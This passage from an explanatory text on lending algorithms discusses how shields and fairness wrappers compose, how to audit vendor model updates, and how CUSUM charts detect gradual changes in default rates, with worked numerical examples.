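Oversight wrappers are usually added after training, which can also cause problems. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that a shield can harm performance more when it is added to a finished agent than when the agent trains with it, because the finished agent may have learned a strategy that conflicts with the shield. An agent trained with the shield has learned to do well within the shield's limits. If the lender buys a collections agent, it should therefore test the agent and the wrapper together, and stop the agent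 whenever the wrapper is out of service.

### Fair parts and unfair combinations

An organisation may use several wrappers that each pass their own test. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that systems that are fair separately can be unfair together. The paper mostly uses individual fairness, which requires people who are similar for a given task to have similar chances.

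In the main example, a job advertiser and a household-goods advertiser compete for one space on a web page. Suppose the job advertiser bids for each of two equally qualified people with probability 0.5. The household-goods advertiser always wins when both bid. It bids for the first person with probability 0.8 and for the second with probability 0.2, because the first is more likely to buy. The first person then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

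Dwork and Ilvento propose choosing one advertiser at random before either bids. If both advertisers are equally likely to be chosen, each person would see the job advertisement with a probability of 0.25. The page would show fewer advertisements, because the space stays empty whenever the chosen advertiser does not bid.

The order of two wrappers can matter in a similar way. Suppose ten northerners and ten southerners apply for loans, and the model approves four northerners and eight southerners. One wrapper equalises the number of approvals between the districts by refusing the riskiest applicants from the district with more approvals. The other keeps only the six safest approvals, because the lender has money for six loans. The six safest of the model's twelve approvals are five southerners and one northerner.

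| Arrangement | Approved, south | Approved, north |
|---|---|---|
| Equalise first, then apply the limit | 4 | 2 |
| Apply the limit first, then equalise | 1 | 1 |
| One rule that applies both conditions | 3 | 3 |

Running the monitors in the first order breaks parity between groups, and running them in the second leaves two-thirds of the money unused. Monitors that enforce safety properties can run in any order, but blocking more decisions can break a rule that compares groups.

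Fairness can also fail across several lenders. Suppose, to adapt another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, that every applicant in group B has a 75 per cent chance of a loan, while half of group A is certain to get one and the other half has a 50 per cent chance, so the average is 75 per cent in both groups. If everyone applies to two such lenders, 93.75 per cent of group B gets at least one loan, but only 87.5 per cent of group A does.

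Correcting the combined result can hide a problem in a subgroup. If household-goods advertisers outbid employers for new mothers, an employer may restore parity between men and women by bidding more for women in general. The employer then reaches more women without children but still misses new mothers. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the components alone cannot establish whether the whole system is fair. The lender should therefore measure approval rates after the last wrapper, and again whenever it adds, removes or reorders one.

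### When the vendor replaces the model

A new version of the algorithm can make the wrapper's old settings wrong even if it predicts better. Suppose separate cut-offs gave northerners and southerners equal approval rates under version 4.2. Version 5 spreads northerners' scores more widely, so 50% of northerners now fall below their cut-off instead of 60%. Before switching, the lender has to run past applications through both versions and recalculate the cut-offs.

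This requires the lender to know that the model has changed. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of four models audited in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Its overall pattern of bias had changed significantly, even though the prompts were identical. The advantage for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, but neither this nor any other single change was significant under the strictest test. Facchini could not determine whether the provider had replaced the model or changed only how it ran.

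Successor models still favoured elite graduates, but not always in the same way. DeepSeek's older model mainly gave them more money, while its successor mainly funded them more often, widening the gap in funding rates from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts per funded start-up would have reported an improvement.

Facchini also examined the documents of six companies that supply such models. Their stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to a newer one and announced this in its changelog, not in the model's responses. Facchini recommends auditing whenever a model changes and recording the model version for every response. The lender can also check for changes itself by submitting the same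 test applications every week, since a conventional scoring model returns different scores only if something has changed.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask whether an audit can cover an update in advance. The owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and the class of models the replacement will come from. In weak auditing, the auditor finds one model in that class with the same gap in approval rates as the current model. In strong auditing, the auditor finds all such models, called the "prospect class". The owner can then switch to any of them without changing the gap by more than a tolerance ε.

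For weak auditing of a finite class with |F| models and a probability of failure δ, a sufficient number of cases is of the order of

(18/ε²) · ln(8|F|/δ)

An audit with 1,000 possible models, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and δ = 0.05 requires about 86,000 cases. A million possible models would require about 136,000, so the number of models matters much less than the tolerance. For infinite classes of models, Ajarra and Basu replace the number of models with the "SP dimension", which measures how many different patterns of treatment between groups the class can produce. It is never larger than the VC dimension, the usual measure of how hard a class is to learn, because the auditor does not need to know every individual decision. If the VC dimension is infinite, neither kind of audit is possible.

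In tests on criminal justice and student data, the researchers replaced a simple model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 cases, they report errors in the estimated gap of 2.3 and 0.8 percentage points respectively, so the method can need far fewer cases than the formula implies.

The method works for the lender only if the vendor discloses which models it might switch to and keeps to that list. The definition of the gap also ignores which group has the higher approval rate, so a model that approves 70 per cent of southerners and 65 per cent of northerners counts as equivalent to one with the rates reversed. The auditor would have to check the gap's direction, accuracy and calibration separately.

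Comparing audits from before and after an update can lead to wrong conclusions about what the update changed. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) reports simulations with logistic regression models in which methods that gave more conclusive results sometimes also gave more wrong ones, including false findings that an update had reduced a disparity.

### An alarm for gradual change

No version number changes when a local employer closes and borrowers' risk rises. A CUSUM chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, detects such changes by adding up small deviations:

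S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Suppose 50 of the lender's loans end each week. Normally about 4 of them end in default, and the lender wants to know if the average rises to 6. Here x_t is the number of defaults in week t, and k is 5, halfway between the two averages. The lender investigates when S reaches 6. In this run, the risk rises at the start of week 4:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
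|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The alarm comes in week 7. No single week would have been strong evidence, since at the normal rate eight or more defaults occur by chance about one week in 23. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a run of good weeks from offsetting later bad ones and delaying the alarm.

A lower alarm level detects the change sooner but causes more false alarms. If defaults are independent, the averages are:

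| Alarm when S reaches | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 3 |
| 6 | 85 | 6 |

If the lender makes 50 new loans a week and loses 20 euros on each after the change, the three extra weeks cost it about 3,000 euros. But the lower level causes roughly three false alarms a year, compared with fewer than one at the higher level. The better choice depends on how often real changes occur and what an investigation costs.

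The real delay is longer, because loans take months to end. Counting missed payments would give an earlier warning, but they are only a proxy for defaults. The chart also covers only the loans the lender made, so if refused applicants become safer, S stays near zero. The lender will find out only if it approves some of them.
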